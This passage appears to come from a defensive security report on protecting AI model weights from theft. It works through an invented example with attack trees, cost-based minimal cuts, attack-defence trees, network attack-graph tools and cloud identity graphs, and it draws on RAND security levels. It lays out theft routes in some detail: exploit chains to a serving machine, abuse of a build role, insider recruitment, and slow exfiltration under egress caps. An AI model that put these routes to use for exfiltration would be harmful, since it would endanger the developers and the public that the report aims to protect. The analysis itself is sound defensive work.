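The running example has four minimal attacks: {a1, a2, x}, {b1, b2, x}, {c1, x} and {c1, y}. A cut that includes x blocks all of them except {c1, y}, so it also needs either c1 or y. A cut without x must include c1, because nothing else stops {c1, x}, as well as one leaf from the account route (a1 or a2) and one from the server route (b1 or b2). This gives six minimal cuts, two with x and four without.

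To compare them, the developer needs the cost of blocking each leaf. The following costs are invented and in thousands of dollars: a1 80, a2 120, b1 400, b2 600, c1 250, x 300 and y 100.

| Minimal cut | Price ($ thousand) |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | 400 |
| {x, c1} | 550 |
| {a1, b1, c1} | 730 |
| {a2, b1, c1} | 770 |
| {a1, b2, c1} | 930 |
| {a2, b2, c1} | 970 |

The cheapest cut closes the two ways out and ignores all the ways in. That works only because the developer has a single gateway.

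### What a smaller budget buys

A developer with less than $400,000 to spend can't stop every attack, but it can make theft more expensive. The defender's Pareto front lists the spending levels at which the thief's lowest cost goes up.

| Spending ($ thousand) | Leaves blocked | Thief's lowest cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 |
| 80 | a1 | 510 |
| 180 | a1, y | 550 |
| 400 | x, y | No modelled attack |

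The developer's first $80,000 of spending raises the thief's minimum cost fivefold. The next $100,000 adds only $40,000 to that cost, and further spending doesn't raise it again until the total reaches $400,000. The first $80,000 is enough to stop a group with $500,000, but an OC3 attacker with $1 million can still afford an attack until the developer buys the full cut.

The last row doesn't include a1, so a developer that buys controls one row at a time until it reaches that row spends $480,000 on a defence that would cost $400,000 if bought directly. It should decide early whether it will ever pay for the full cut.

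Blocking a1 removes the cheapest attack but leaves the insider with a storage device, who is the most likely to succeed unnoticed. A developer more worried about undetected theft would block y first, but that option isn't on this front because the cheapest remaining attack would still cost $100,000.

The front also doesn't show how many routes stay open. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia argue in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs* that several attack paths together are less secure than any one of them alone. Blocking a1 and c1 costs $330,000 and leaves the thief's minimum cost at $550,000. Blocking a1 and y leaves the same minimum for $180,000, so the front excludes the first option, even though it leaves one route open instead of two. If the thief tries every remaining route, the chance of theft is 4% with a1 and c1 blocked and 11.2% with a1 and y blocked.

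### When the controls leak

So far each control has blocked its leaf completely, and few real controls do. Suppose that the $300,000 spent on x only cuts its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1, and the $100,000 spent on y cuts its chance from 0.5 to 0.1. The calculation for a thief who tries every leaf again splits on x:

0.1 × 0.496 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.068

The controls reduce the chance of theft by about three-quarters, from 0.258 to roughly one in 15. That chance remains despite the finding of "no modelled attack", and it doesn't include attacks that the tree leaves out.

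When controls let some attacks through, a minimal cut is no longer obviously desirable. The next table assumes that the controls on a1, b1 and c1 also reduce the chance of success to a quarter of its original value.

| Leaves with a leaky control | Price ($ thousand) | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 400 | 6.8% |
| x, y, a1 | 480 | 5.1% |
| a1, b1, c1 | 730 | 7.2% |
| x, y, a1, c1 | 730 | 2.5% |
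| x, y, a1, b1, c1 | 1,130 | 1.9% |

Two of these defences, {a1, b1, c1} and {x, y, a1, c1}, cost $730,000 each. Only the first is a minimal cut, because perfect controls at x and y would block every route without a1 and c1. With leaky controls, however, the second set leaves about a third as much risk as the first. Most attacks have to get past two controls, and the developer hasn't spent $400,000 blocking b1, the first step of a route that was unlikely to work.

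I'd start with the cheapest cut, then spend any further money on the leaf where each dollar most reduces the remaining chance of theft. Here that leaf is a1, where $80,000 lowers the chance by 1.6 percentage points.

### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree can show how an attacker responds to a control, which an ordinary attack tree cannot. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) credits the general form to a 2011 paper by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues. This form lets the defender place a countermeasure at any node, including the root, and lets the attacker counter it in turn. Some other methods let the defender act only at the leaves.

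In the version that Copae and colleagues use, attack and defence meet at an inhibition gate. The gate has two children, one belonging to each side. It passes on the first child's result unless the second child is active. In the running example, the leaf x might become:

```
x   Send the copy out over the network
    stopped by   d1  Cap on egress at the gateway
       undone by    e1  Switch the cap off with a stolen
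                        administrator account
          stopped by   d2  Require a second person to
                           approve changes to the gateway
```

The copy gets out if x ∧ ¬(d1 ∧ ¬(e1 ∧ ¬d2)) is true, where ¬ means "not". In words, the thief sends the file, and either there is no cap or the thief switches it off without needing anyone else's approval.

Suppose d1 costs $300,000, the figure already set for x, d2 costs $40,000, and e1 costs the thief $60,000. A developer that buys only the old cut, d1 and the control on y, spends $400,000, but the thief can steal a session, switch off the cap and take the weights for $160,000. Blocking a1 for $80,000 gives a much better result. The original list omitted d2, which is worth more than most of the controls on it. Adding d2 raises the price of a complete defence to $440,000 and leaves the other points on the front unchanged.

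In Copae and colleagues' attack-defence trees, the defender chooses first, and the attacker then picks the cheapest attack that still works. This order suits locks, limits and approval rules, which are in place before the thief arrives. It is also cautious, since it assumes the thief knows exactly which controls exist. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Algorithms for Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, criticise most work on attack graphs for not considering how attackers react to different defences.

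### Calculating the defender's front

For a tree with no shared nodes, Copae and colleagues work up from the leaves, as in the calculations for the attacker, but each node carries a list of pairs: what the defender spends and what the attacker must then pay. One of their examples has two alternative attacks that cost 5 and 10 units, which the defender can block for 4 and 8 units. The first branch gives (0, 5) and (4, ∞), and the second gives (0, 10) and (8, ∞). At the OR node the defender's spending adds up, while the attacker takes the cheaper branch:

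- Block neither: (0, 5)
- Block the second only: (8, 5)
- Block the first only: (4, 10)
- Block both: (12, ∞)

The second pair goes, because the defender pays 8 units for nothing. The other three are the front.

When a tree has shared nodes, this method counts some costs more than once, so the software uses a binary decision diagram instead. All the defences must come before any of the attacks in the diagram, because the defender moves first.

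Copae and colleagues tested both methods on a published tree about stealing money from a bank account, at a cash machine or through online banking. They took the attacker's costs, in arbitrary units, from the earlier publication and added costs for the defences. Phishing appears twice in the tree because it can yield both the username and the password.

| Method | Front: (defender's spending, attacker's lowest cost) |
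|---|---|
| Phishing counted once (correct) | (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140) |
| Phishing counted twice | (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165) |

Earlier methods would have returned only the last attacker cost, 140, or 165 if they counted phishing twice. They considered only attacks that the defender can't prevent, which amounts to assuming the defender has an unlimited budget. The value 140 is no help to a bank with 20 units to spend, but the front shows that 20 units buy very little and that the bank needs 50 to make a real difference.

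The second row is worse than uninformative. It implies that 30 units raise the attacker's cost to 150, when the correct figure is 90.

Stronger passwords appear nowhere on the front in the second row, and Copae and colleagues conclude that the bank should avoid that measure. The model supports only the narrower conclusion that stronger passwords don't raise the cost of the cheapest attack in this tree. They may still compensate for a leaky control elsewhere or help against an attack missing from the tree.

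Speed shouldn't be an obstacle to analysing a tree of weight theft. On random trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the upward method took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagram about 1,000 seconds. In the worst case, though, each extra defence doubles the length of the front. Copae and colleagues list more serious limits. Their case study leaves out uncertain values, systems that change during an attack, and organisational constraints. They don't model defences that sometimes fail, which they leave to future work, so their front has the same weakness as the $400,000 row above.

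### The same problem on attack graphs

In a computed attack graph, the counterpart of a cut is a critical set of actions, whose removal leaves no path from the start to the goal. Sheyner and Wing give an example with a graph of 362 states. Removing one way of capturing a user's login shrinks it to 213 states, and removing a way of gaining administrator rights shrinks it to 66, but the attacker can still reach the goal in a graph 82% smaller than the original. Their software then finds a single action, a scan through a misconfigured web proxy, whose removal from the original graph leaves it empty. The number of states a fix removes is therefore a poor guide to which fix to make.

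Finding the smallest critical set is NP-complete. Sheyner and Wing translate it into the hitting set problem and then into set cover, for which textbooks offer fast approximate methods. The usual method is greedy and repeatedly chooses the action that stops the most remaining attacks for its price.

The greedy method produces a slightly too expensive cut on the running example. It first picks a1, which stops one attack for $80,000, then y, which stops one more for $100,000, and finally x, which stops the last two for $300,000. The total is $480,000. Blocking x makes a1 unnecessary, but the method doesn't revisit earlier choices. A final pass that tries removing each leaf in turn is worth adding, because it would drop a1 and recover the $400,000 cut.

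Defenders can't always remove an action directly, because some of its preconditions exist only as a result of earlier steps. In the three-machine example, reading the weight store requires administrator access to the evaluation server, which the attacker gains during the attack. The defender can't remove that access in advance, but can delete the stored credential or patch the flaw. Wang, Noel and Jajodia (2006), in *Minimum-cost network hardening using attack graphs*, therefore restrict solutions to conditions that hold before the attack starts, each of which the defender can disable independently.

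Six years later, in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012) objected that exact solutions of such methods do not scale to large networks, and that pricing each measure separately is unrealistic because patching many machines may cost nearly the same as patching one. The second objection also applies to the invented prices. If one new login system blocked both a1 and a2, adding 80 and 120 would overstate its price.

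Some planning tools find the best use of a fixed budget. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects the mitigations on the top-ranked attack paths, gives each a value, and solves a knapsack problem to maximize the total value within the budget. A team can carry out the resulting plan in one work cycle. But considering only the top paths can miss attacks. In the running example, blocking a1 and y costs $180,000 and stops the two cheapest attacks, but leaves the other two. Adding up separate values also suits cuts poorly, because a control's value in a cut depends on which other controls the developer has bought.

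A different approach lets the defender strengthen every control a little. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the defender divides a fixed total of protection among the controls, and the attacker, after each success or failure, chooses which control to attack next. The value of an attack is the expected value of

*e*^(−λ*T*)

where *T* is the time the attacker takes to reach the goal and λ sets how fast the prize loses value. If λ is 0.1 per month, a theft after a year is worth about 30% of an immediate one. This is a sensible way to think about weights, which lose much of their value when better models come out. A control that merely delays the thief counts for nothing in a minimal cut but has a clear value here.

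### Controls that fail together

The table of leaky controls assumed that each control fails independently. Kordy and colleagues list independence of all the leaves among the extra assumptions that probability calculations may need. This assumption is often doubtful for security controls. For example, the same administrators may run the egress cap and the login system from the same accounts.

Shared failure hurts layered defences most. Suppose an attack has to pass two controls, each of which stops it completely when working but is down 10% of the time. If the controls fail independently, both are down 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both are down 10% of the time, the same as with only one control.

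In the cheapest cut, by contrast, each attack faces only one of the two controls. At least one control is down 19% of the time if they fail independently, compared with 10% if they fail together. When they fail together, all four attacks become possible at once.

RAND deals with this by asking for independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely. It asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers should attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

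In the tree, two layers can mean two cuts that share no leaf, such as {x, y} and {a1, b1, c1}, which together cost $1.13 million. The running example can't have a third such cut, because every cut must include a leaf from the attack {c1, x}, and the first two cuts already use both of its leaves. To reach four layers, the developer would need several controls on the same leaf, and those are the controls most likely to share a weakness.

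Buying the layers from different suppliers can help. Borbor, Wang and colleagues (2016) note that existing hardening methods mostly address known vulnerabilities, and they study diversity as protection against unknown ones. If two layers run the same software, one undiscovered flaw lets an attacker through both. Even two separate flaws of the same type may not count as two full obstacles, because an attacker who has exploited the first already has the tools and experience for the second.

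### Controls that get in the way of work

The price of a control should include the cost of the legitimate work it prevents. If capping egress cost the researchers more than $330,000 in lost time, {a1, b1, c1} would become cheaper than {x, y}. The cost of lost time may be much harder to estimate than the price of the equipment.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow people down. Some said that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also had a "heated debate" about limiting the output rate. Some considered it extremely useful, with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and seriously harmful to that work. RAND also notes that much popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access to the weights,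 so its SL3 rules would exclude that software.

One way to handle this is to treat the work that must continue as a requirement. Homer and Ou (2009) turn an attack graph into a logical formula, add security and usability requirements, and use a solver to search for a configuration that meets them all. For the invented developer, a requirement might be that researchers can still run experiments on the full model. Any cut that breaks this requirement is ruled out before prices are compared.

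A developer can also treat disruption as another axis of the Pareto front. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) does this for BlackEnergy, an attack on industrial systems, weighing exposure and impact against system availability. Across 10,000 trials, the best sets of countermeasures left the attack with a similar chance of success, and even the top set left it at about 15%. When options are this similar in how well they stop an attack, the developer may as well pick the one that disrupts work least.

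### Controls that block each leaf

RAND's benchmarks name a control for every leaf of the running example. The last column gives an obvious way for each to leak.

| Leaf | Control | Level | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Hardware security keys for logging in | SL2 | A session that is already open |
| a2, c1 | Software that lets staff use the weights without reading them directly | SL3 | A flaw in that software |
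| c1 | Approval by several people for any full copy | SL3 | Two insiders, or a careless approver |
| b1 | A strict list of permitted applications | SL4 | A flaw in a permitted application |
| b2 | Confidential computing | SL4 | Physical attacks on the chips |
| x | A limit on output rate, built into the hardware | SL4 | A small copy, sent slowly |
| y | A ban on unauthorised devices near the weights | SL4 | A device that searches miss |

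The cheapest cut, {x, y}, therefore corresponds to an egress limit and a device ban. RAND suggests limiting egress to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the invented 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year. A full copy would take 20 years to leave, but the copy that is 16 times smaller would take 15 months, only just longer than the 12 months in the root goal. RAND anticipates this and advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. The allowance then falls to 10 gigabytes a year, and the small copy takes more than 12 years.

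Exceptions for researchers can undo much of this. RAND suggests, as one option at SL3, a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A thief would need over ten years to take the small copy through one account, but only two and a half months through all 50, unless a limit on the total stopped them first.

Two-person approval, which Anthropic also lists among its controls, makes c1 more expensive without blocking it, because the thief must recruit a second insider. If the second insider also costs $500,000, the cost of the storage-device route rises from $510,000 to $1.01 million, just beyond an OC3 attacker's budget. This works only if the second person checks each request rather than approving it out of habit. The rule also has to cover changes to the controls themselves, such as d2 in the attack-defence tree, and RAND asks for at least two people to approve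 any update to sensitive code.

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was an important next step. In mid-2024, though, RAND said the technology was not yet ready for production, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. A developer should check how much its own chips have improved since then before giving b2 a low value.

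For SL5, RAND goes further and proposes storing the weights only inside specialised hardware that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. If every copy were inside such a device, no role could read the weights, code on the server couldn't reach them, and no insider would have read access to sell. This one control would therefore block a2, b2 and c1. If those three steps are blocked by separately priced controls, this cut is the most expensive of the six, at $970,000, but a shared device would make it the cheapest at any price below $400,000. RAND knew of no existing implementation in 2024.

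## Generating network attack graphs from infrastructure data

Leaf b1 of the running example, "run code on a serving machine", covers every route an attacker could take through the developer's network to get there. Three software tools from the early 2000s can look for these routes: MulVAL from Princeton University, NetSPA from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Topological Vulnerability Analysis (TVA) from George Mason University.

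### Collecting the data

The software needs data on which machines exist, which can connect to each other, what flaws their programs have, and who has accounts on each machine.

In *MulVAL*, Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) use a scanner on each machine to find known flaws by comparing the installed software with published definitions. The scanner can't determine whether the attacker needs prior access to the machine or what privileges a flaw gives, so this information comes from a vulnerability database. In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) found such databases incomplete and inconsistent, so for NetSPA they trained a classifier on 215 flaws they had analysed by hand. In tests, it was nearly always right about the access needed and right more than 90% of the time about the effect.

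Working out which machines can connect to each other is harder. A scan from one address misses any connection that a firewall allows only from another address, so NetSPA reads the firewall rules. A network of 1,000 machines with 20 open ports each has 20 million combinations of source machine, target machine and port to check. NetSPA reduces this number by grouping machines that the firewalls treat alike. For two subnets of 200 machines each, with one open port per machine, grouping can cut the number of combinations from 160,000 to 800.

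Some facts still have to come from people. MulVAL's users enter by hand who has which account and where the important data is stored. Weights need one entry for every copy, so a copy missing from the inventory will also be missing from the graph.

### Applying a rule to a small cluster

Suppose the fictional developer's serving cluster has four machines. The front end receives customers' requests, and the serving machine holds the decrypted weights in memory. A storage server holds the programs that the serving machine runs, and a monitoring server collects statistics. The tool has gathered these invented facts:

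1. Anyone on the internet can reach port 443 on the front end.
2. The program listening on that port runs as administrator and has a known flaw that lets an outsider run code.
3. The front end can reach port 8000 on the serving machine.
4. The program listening on that port runs under an account called "model" and has a similar flaw.
5. The front end can change files on the storage server, including the serving machine's programs.
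6. The front end can reach the monitoring server, which also has such a flaw but can't connect to any other machine.

The tool combines the facts by means of rules. This one paraphrases MulVAL's rule for attacks over a network:

```
IF    a program on machine M has a known flaw that lets
      an outsider run code
AND   the program listens on port P and runs as user U
AND   the attacker can reach port P on machine M
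THEN  the attacker can run code on machine M as user U
```

The tool can substitute any machine, port and user for the variables M, P and U. When M is the front end, P is port 443 and U is the administrator, all three conditions hold, so the attacker can run code on the front end as administrator.

Under a second rule, an attacker who can run code on one machine can reach any port on another machine that the network lets the first machine reach. This gives the attacker access to port 8000 on the serving machine. The first rule then applies again, so the attacker can run code there as "model", which achieves b1.

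MulVAL also has rules for shared files. An administrator on a machine that can write to shared storage can change the files there, and anyone who can change a program can run code on the machines that use it. Together with fact 5, these rules give a second route to b1, which doesn't need the flaw in the serving machine's program.

The rules describe general methods of attack, so a newly published flaw normally requires new data but no new rule.

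### Searching forward or backward

A forward search, such as the one NetSPA uses, starts from what the attacker initially has. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts and repeats until nothing new appears. In the invented cluster, a forward search would find that the attacker can take over the front end, the monitoring server and the serving machine, and can change files on the storage server.

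A backward search starts from the goal. The tool finds the rules that could lead to "run code on the serving machine" and checks each of their conditions in the same way, until it reaches facts or runs out of rules. *Extending Logical Attack Graphs for Efficient Vulnerability Analysis* (Saha, 2008) describes how MulVAL answers queries like this, using only the facts that a query needs. In principle, the search can ignore the monitoring server, from which the attacker can't reach the goal, but MulVAL may save less work in practice because its rule for movement between machines first finds every machine on which the attacker can run code.

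A backward search suits a single goal such as b1, while a forward search is more useful for finding everything an intruder could reach from a starting point such as one engineer's laptop.

### Why early graphs grew too large

In the earliest graphs, each node described the state of the whole network. With 20 machines, each either controlled by the attacker or not, there are 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. Many paths through such a graph differ only in the order of unrelated steps. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) reports a test of the model-checking tool that Sheyner and colleagues had built. For a network of only 10 machines with five flaws each, the tool took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

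The remedy was to assume monotonicity, meaning that attackers never lose a privilege once they gain it. After the tool concludes that the attacker controls the front end, it treats this as true for the rest of the analysis. The graph then needs only one node for each conclusion, and the order of unrelated steps no longer matters.

In the 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues prove that MulVAL's graph grows no faster than the square of the number of machines, because its most demanding rule applies to pairs of machines. They generated graphs for 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary PC, but this used nearly all of its 1 gigabyte of memory. They ran the older tool on a slower computer, which exaggerates MulVAL's advantage but doesn't explain the older tool's exponential growth.

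Real attackers do sometimes lose privileges. In Saha's example, an attack crashes the service it exploits, so a later attack on the same service fails. A crash on the serving machine could also clear the weights from memory before the attacker reaches b2, and a defender who notices the attacker can shut off all access. Ignoring these losses overstates the attacker's abilities, which is safer for a defender than understating them.

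NetSPA also has gaps that understate what an attacker can do. Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model an attacker who loosens a firewall's rules, a step similar to switching off the egress cap (e1 in the attack-defence tree). It also misses some uses of stolen passwords, where the machine that stored the password can't reach the machine it opens.

### MulVAL, NetSPA and TVA compared

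| | MulVAL | NetSPA | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of known flaws | A scanner on each machine | Network scans of each subnet | Scan reports |
| Source of connections | A list from a firewall-management tool | Firewall rules | Scans from each subnet in early work, later also firewall rules |
| Main work done by hand | Accounts, data locations and access policy | Network layout | Descriptions of exploits |
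| Search | Backward from a query | Forward from the attacker's start | From a chosen start to a chosen goal |
| Largest reported scale | 2,000 simulated machines in 16 seconds | 3,400 real machines; more than 40,000 simulated | "Tens or hundreds" of machines |

The times exclude scanning, and all the figures are from 2006 or earlier. Lippmann and colleagues quote TVA's scale from an estimate by its developers. They also give an upper bound on its work of *H*⁶, where *H* is the number of machines. Doubling the number of machines could therefore multiply the work by 64, compared with 4 for a method that grows as *H*². In their 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues call the sixth-power bound very conservative and say they could find no measurements on large networks.

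TVA and NetSPA both make worst-case assumptions about known flaws. According to an extract on the publisher's site InformIT, TVA treats a flaw as exploitable even when nobody has reported working exploit code. CSIS, the George Mason research centre behind TVA, later developed it into a tool called CAULDRON.

NetSPA has the best evidence from real networks. Its developers tried it at a military site and on two networks at their own laboratory, with 200 to 3,400 computers. Each analysis took a few minutes. The scanners typically reported flaws on hundreds of computers, but NetSPA usually left fewer than ten to check by hand. The checks found wrong firewall rules, unpatched servers and false alarms from the scanners. These trials show that the tool saved the administrators work, but they did not test whether an attacker would have taken the routes it found.

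The simulations suggest that complicated firewalls can affect run time more than the number of machines does. A network of 40,085 machines with 50 address-specific firewall rules took about 96 minutes. A network with 10,085 machines, 2,000 such rules, and three times as many open ports per machine took almost three hours.

An AI cluster may be easier to analyse than its size suggests, because many of its machines are nearly identical. In 2005, Ou and colleagues suggested that a tool might treat 12,000 machines of a dozen kinds as 12 machines, but they hadn't worked out when this would be safe. One machine with a forgotten debugging account could make the result wrong. To build its most compact type of graph, NetSPA starts with large groups and splits them whenever it finds that an attacker can compromise some members but not others, which is a sensible precaution for a training cluster too.

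### What a graph of an AI cluster needs

The older tools mainly model servers, user accounts and firewalls. To cover a training or serving cluster, an analyst would need to add facts and rules such as these:

| Component | Facts to collect | Rule to add |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns work to machines | Who may submit jobs, where they run and under which account | Anyone who can act as a permitted user can run code on those machines |
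| Container platform, which packages programs and runs them side by side | Which containers share a machine and what each can do outside its container | Code in a container with administrator rights over the machine can control the other containers on it |
| Machine-learning pipeline | Which code and files each stage loads and who can change them | Anyone who can change code that a later stage runs can run code at that stage |
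| Shared storage | Which machines can read or change each folder | Anyone with enough access to such a machine can do the same |
| Memory of the serving machine | Which accounts can read the decrypted weights | Anyone who can run code under such an account can copy the weights |

Only the row on shared storage closely matches the MulVAL rules published in 2005. MulVAL records the location of data as a folder on a machine, but decrypted weights in memory aren't in a folder. Without the rule in the memory row, the graph would stop at b1 and never reach b2. The scheduler's rule requires no flaw, so a vulnerability scan wouldn't reveal that route.

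Newer tools cover container platforms such as Kubernetes. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) describes *KubeHound* as building a graph from saved Kubernetes configuration files. The paper's own tool, KuTIE, draws its links from live traffic, so its paths follow connections that the services use. For weight theft, I would start with the permitted connections. If the front end has never changed a file on the storage server, a graph of past traffic could leave out the second route to b1, even though an attacker could still take it.

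According to the same paper, MulVAL's detailed paths require writing rules by hand for each environment. A developer with its own scheduler would have to write many of these rules itself.

Clusters also change during analysis, as the platform starts containers and moves them between machines. *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) finds that attack-graph tools, including published cloud extensions, still produce their graphs in batches.

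Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues reach a similar view in *SoK* (March 2026), a systematic review of 73 papers that combine attack graphs with intrusion detection systems, which raise alerts about suspicious activity. They write that generating the graphs is still a key challenge because the number of possible paths grows so quickly, and that using them in real time on varied, changing networks is an open problem. Most of the papers assume that the analyst combines attack graphs and intrusion detection once and that nothing changes afterwards.

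In 46 of the 73 papers, the researchers build graphs from the alerts themselves. These graphs can help reconstruct an attack in progress, but they are a poor substitute for infrastructure data when planning against theft, because a route nobody has tried produces no alerts. The review selected papers on combining the two technologies, so it provides little evidence about how well commercial graph tools work by themselves.

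### What the graph leaves out

Lippmann and colleagues exclude physical attacks and social engineering, so this kind of graph doesn't cover leaf y or the recruitment in c1. An analyst can model an insider who is already connected to the network by starting the search from that insider's position, but has to decide which people to treat as possible attackers.

That decision can change which flaws matter. In 2005, Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on the administrators' machines in a network with 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one let an outsider in. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had one. They patched only the flaw that let outsiders in, which avoided a reboot. A developer in the middle of a long training run would also want to avoid reboots, but the running example includes insiders, so the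 developer couldn't dismiss the other three flaws by trusting everyone with an account.

MulVAL also left out flaws that expose data without letting the attacker run code, because the database didn't specify what data they exposed. MulVAL's rules covered 84% of the flaws in the Red Hat Linux definitions. The remaining 16% may matter more for weight theft than for attacks on an ordinary network, since a flaw that exposes a serving machine's memory could give a thief part of b2 without b1.

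Scans don't detect unknown flaws, but MulVAL can add a hypothetical flaw to each program in turn and check whether the attacker can then reach the goal. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, testing all the flaws one at a time took 12 seconds, and testing every pair took 273 seconds. If the fictional developer patched all the known flaws, one new flaw in the front end's program would reopen the route through the storage server. This check shows where the defence depends on a single program, but not how likely anyone is to find a flaw in it.

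### Turning a leaf into a query

The analyst connects the graph to the tree by rewriting a leaf as a question with a starting point and a goal. For leaf b1, the question could be "Starting from the internet with no account, can an attacker run code on any machine that holds decrypted weights?" The question for leaf a2 would start from an employee's session, and its answer would depend mainly on permissions.

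If the search finds no route, b1 should stay in the tree, because the search rules out only the routes that its data and rules describe. The attacker may still find a new flaw.

If the answer is yes, the relevant part of the graph can replace the leaf. The 2006 paper by Ou and colleagues calls MulVAL's graph a special case of Schneier's attack tree. Each use of a rule is an AND node, because all its conditions must hold, and each conclusion is an OR node, because several rules may lead to it. In the invented cluster, b1 becomes:

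```
b1  Run code on the serving machine                     (AND)
    f   Exploit the flaw in the front end's program
    Get from the front end to the serving machine       (OR)
       g   Exploit the flaw in the serving program
       h   Replace a program on the storage server
```

The server route now has two minimal attacks, {f, g, b2, x} and {f, h, b2, x}. Patching the serving program blocks only the first, while patching the front end blocks both. If f also appears beneath another leaf, the analyst must treat it as one shared leaf, as with x.

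The graph may contain loops that the analyst has to remove first. For example, if the serving machine can also change files on the storage server, an attacker who controls the serving machine can replace the program it runs and gain control of it again, which adds nothing to the attack. But the analyst can't safely delete every link that points backward, because some may belong to a genuine route.

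The answer to the query also affects the leaf's values. The graph doesn't include a cost or a chance of success, though some graphs record more than whether a route exists. In Sheyner and Wing's model, each action can be detectable or stealthy depending on the machines involved, which could help estimate the attacker's chance of going unnoticed.

In the running example, the $400,000 cost of b1 assumes that the thief has to find a new flaw. Suppose that exploiting the two known flaws, f and g, costs $5,000 in total. The cost of the server route then falls from $550,000 to $155,000. Blocking a1 for $80,000 would raise the thief's lowest cost only to $155,000, not to the $510,000 calculated earlier, so the developer should patch the front end before relying on the $510,000 figure.

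## Mapping identity and permission paths to cloud-hosted weights

A thief may not need a software flaw to achieve leaf a2 of the running example, "reach a role that can read the weights". People and programs on a cloud platform get access through accounts and roles, so a thief who takes over the right account can use its existing permissions. An identity graph maps these routes, with accounts, roles and resources as nodes and permissions as links.

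According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), attackers first got in through identity problems in 83% of the incidents that its responders handled on major cloud and online software platforms in the second half of 2025. These problems include phishing, stolen credentials, malicious insiders and abuse of a supplier's access. Attackers exploited a software vulnerability in only 2%. But 44.5% of attacks on Google Cloud's own customers started from vulnerable software, so a developer needs the network graph as well as the identity graph. These figures describe only how attackers got in.

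The same report describes attackers who went from a developer's own machine to full control of a cloud environment in under 72 hours by abusing the trust between the cloud platform and a build system, which tests and deploys code automatically. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), a product announcement from a graph software vendor, summarises a case of this kind. The attackers controlled an account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. They found another account's token among the stored secrets and used it to take over a role in the victim's production cloud. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* covers a separate case, in which the compromised account could change a program that ran under a more powerful role.

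### Nodes and links

A graph for weight theft needs nodes for people, service accounts (which programs use), build systems, roles, storage and encryption keys. Four kinds of link are enough for a first version:

| Link | What it means | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Can assume | An identity may take on a role | All of the role's permissions |
| Can modify | An identity may change code or an access rule | The permissions that the code runs with, or whatever the new rule allows |
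| Can read | An identity may copy data from a store | The file, which may still be encrypted |
| Can decrypt | An identity may use a key | Readable weights, if the attacker can also get the file |

"Can modify" is the easiest to overlook because it may have no visible connection to the weights. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogues ways to gain permissions in Amazon Web Services (AWS) under five types. Four involve changing or creating something. An identity may be able to change its own permissions, take over another identity directly, start a new program under a more powerful role, or change an existing program that has such a role. The fifth is reading credentials left in a resource.

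Some facts belong in the graph even though they don't move an attacker forward. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free tool that builds identity graphs of AWS with 156 kinds of link, but its path search follows only 36 of them. For example, a role's trust policy lists who may assume the role, but a listed identity may still lack the permission it needs to do so. The tool records the trust but follows a link only if the identity can assume the role.

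### An example with 430 routes

Suppose that in the fictional developer's graph, the build system consists of a code repository and the build role under which its code runs.

```
400 employees         can modify    build system
Build system          can assume    training role T
30 support accounts   can assume    training role T
Training role T       can read      weight store
Training role T       can decrypt   with the weights' key
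```

None of the 400 employees has direct permission to read the weights, but code that any of them adds to the repository runs as the build role, which can assume T. If we count one route for each starting account, 430 routes lead to the weights, and all of them pass through T.

| Change | Routes left for one person | Work it could disrupt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | None |
| Stop support accounts assuming T | 400 | Support for training jobs |
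| Stop the build role assuming T | 30 | Automatic training jobs |
| Let only code approved by a second person run as the build role | 30 | Quick experiments |
| Move the decrypt permission from T to a role that needs two-person approval | 0 | Jobs that reload saved weights |

The number of routes is a poor measure of risk, because a thief needs only one. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given account within a year, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one of the 430 accounts is 98.7%. Removing the build link eliminates 93% of the routes but still leaves a 26% chance, and an attacker who knows about the 30 support accounts would target them. Removing the support accounts' link instead would lower the chance only to 98.2%.

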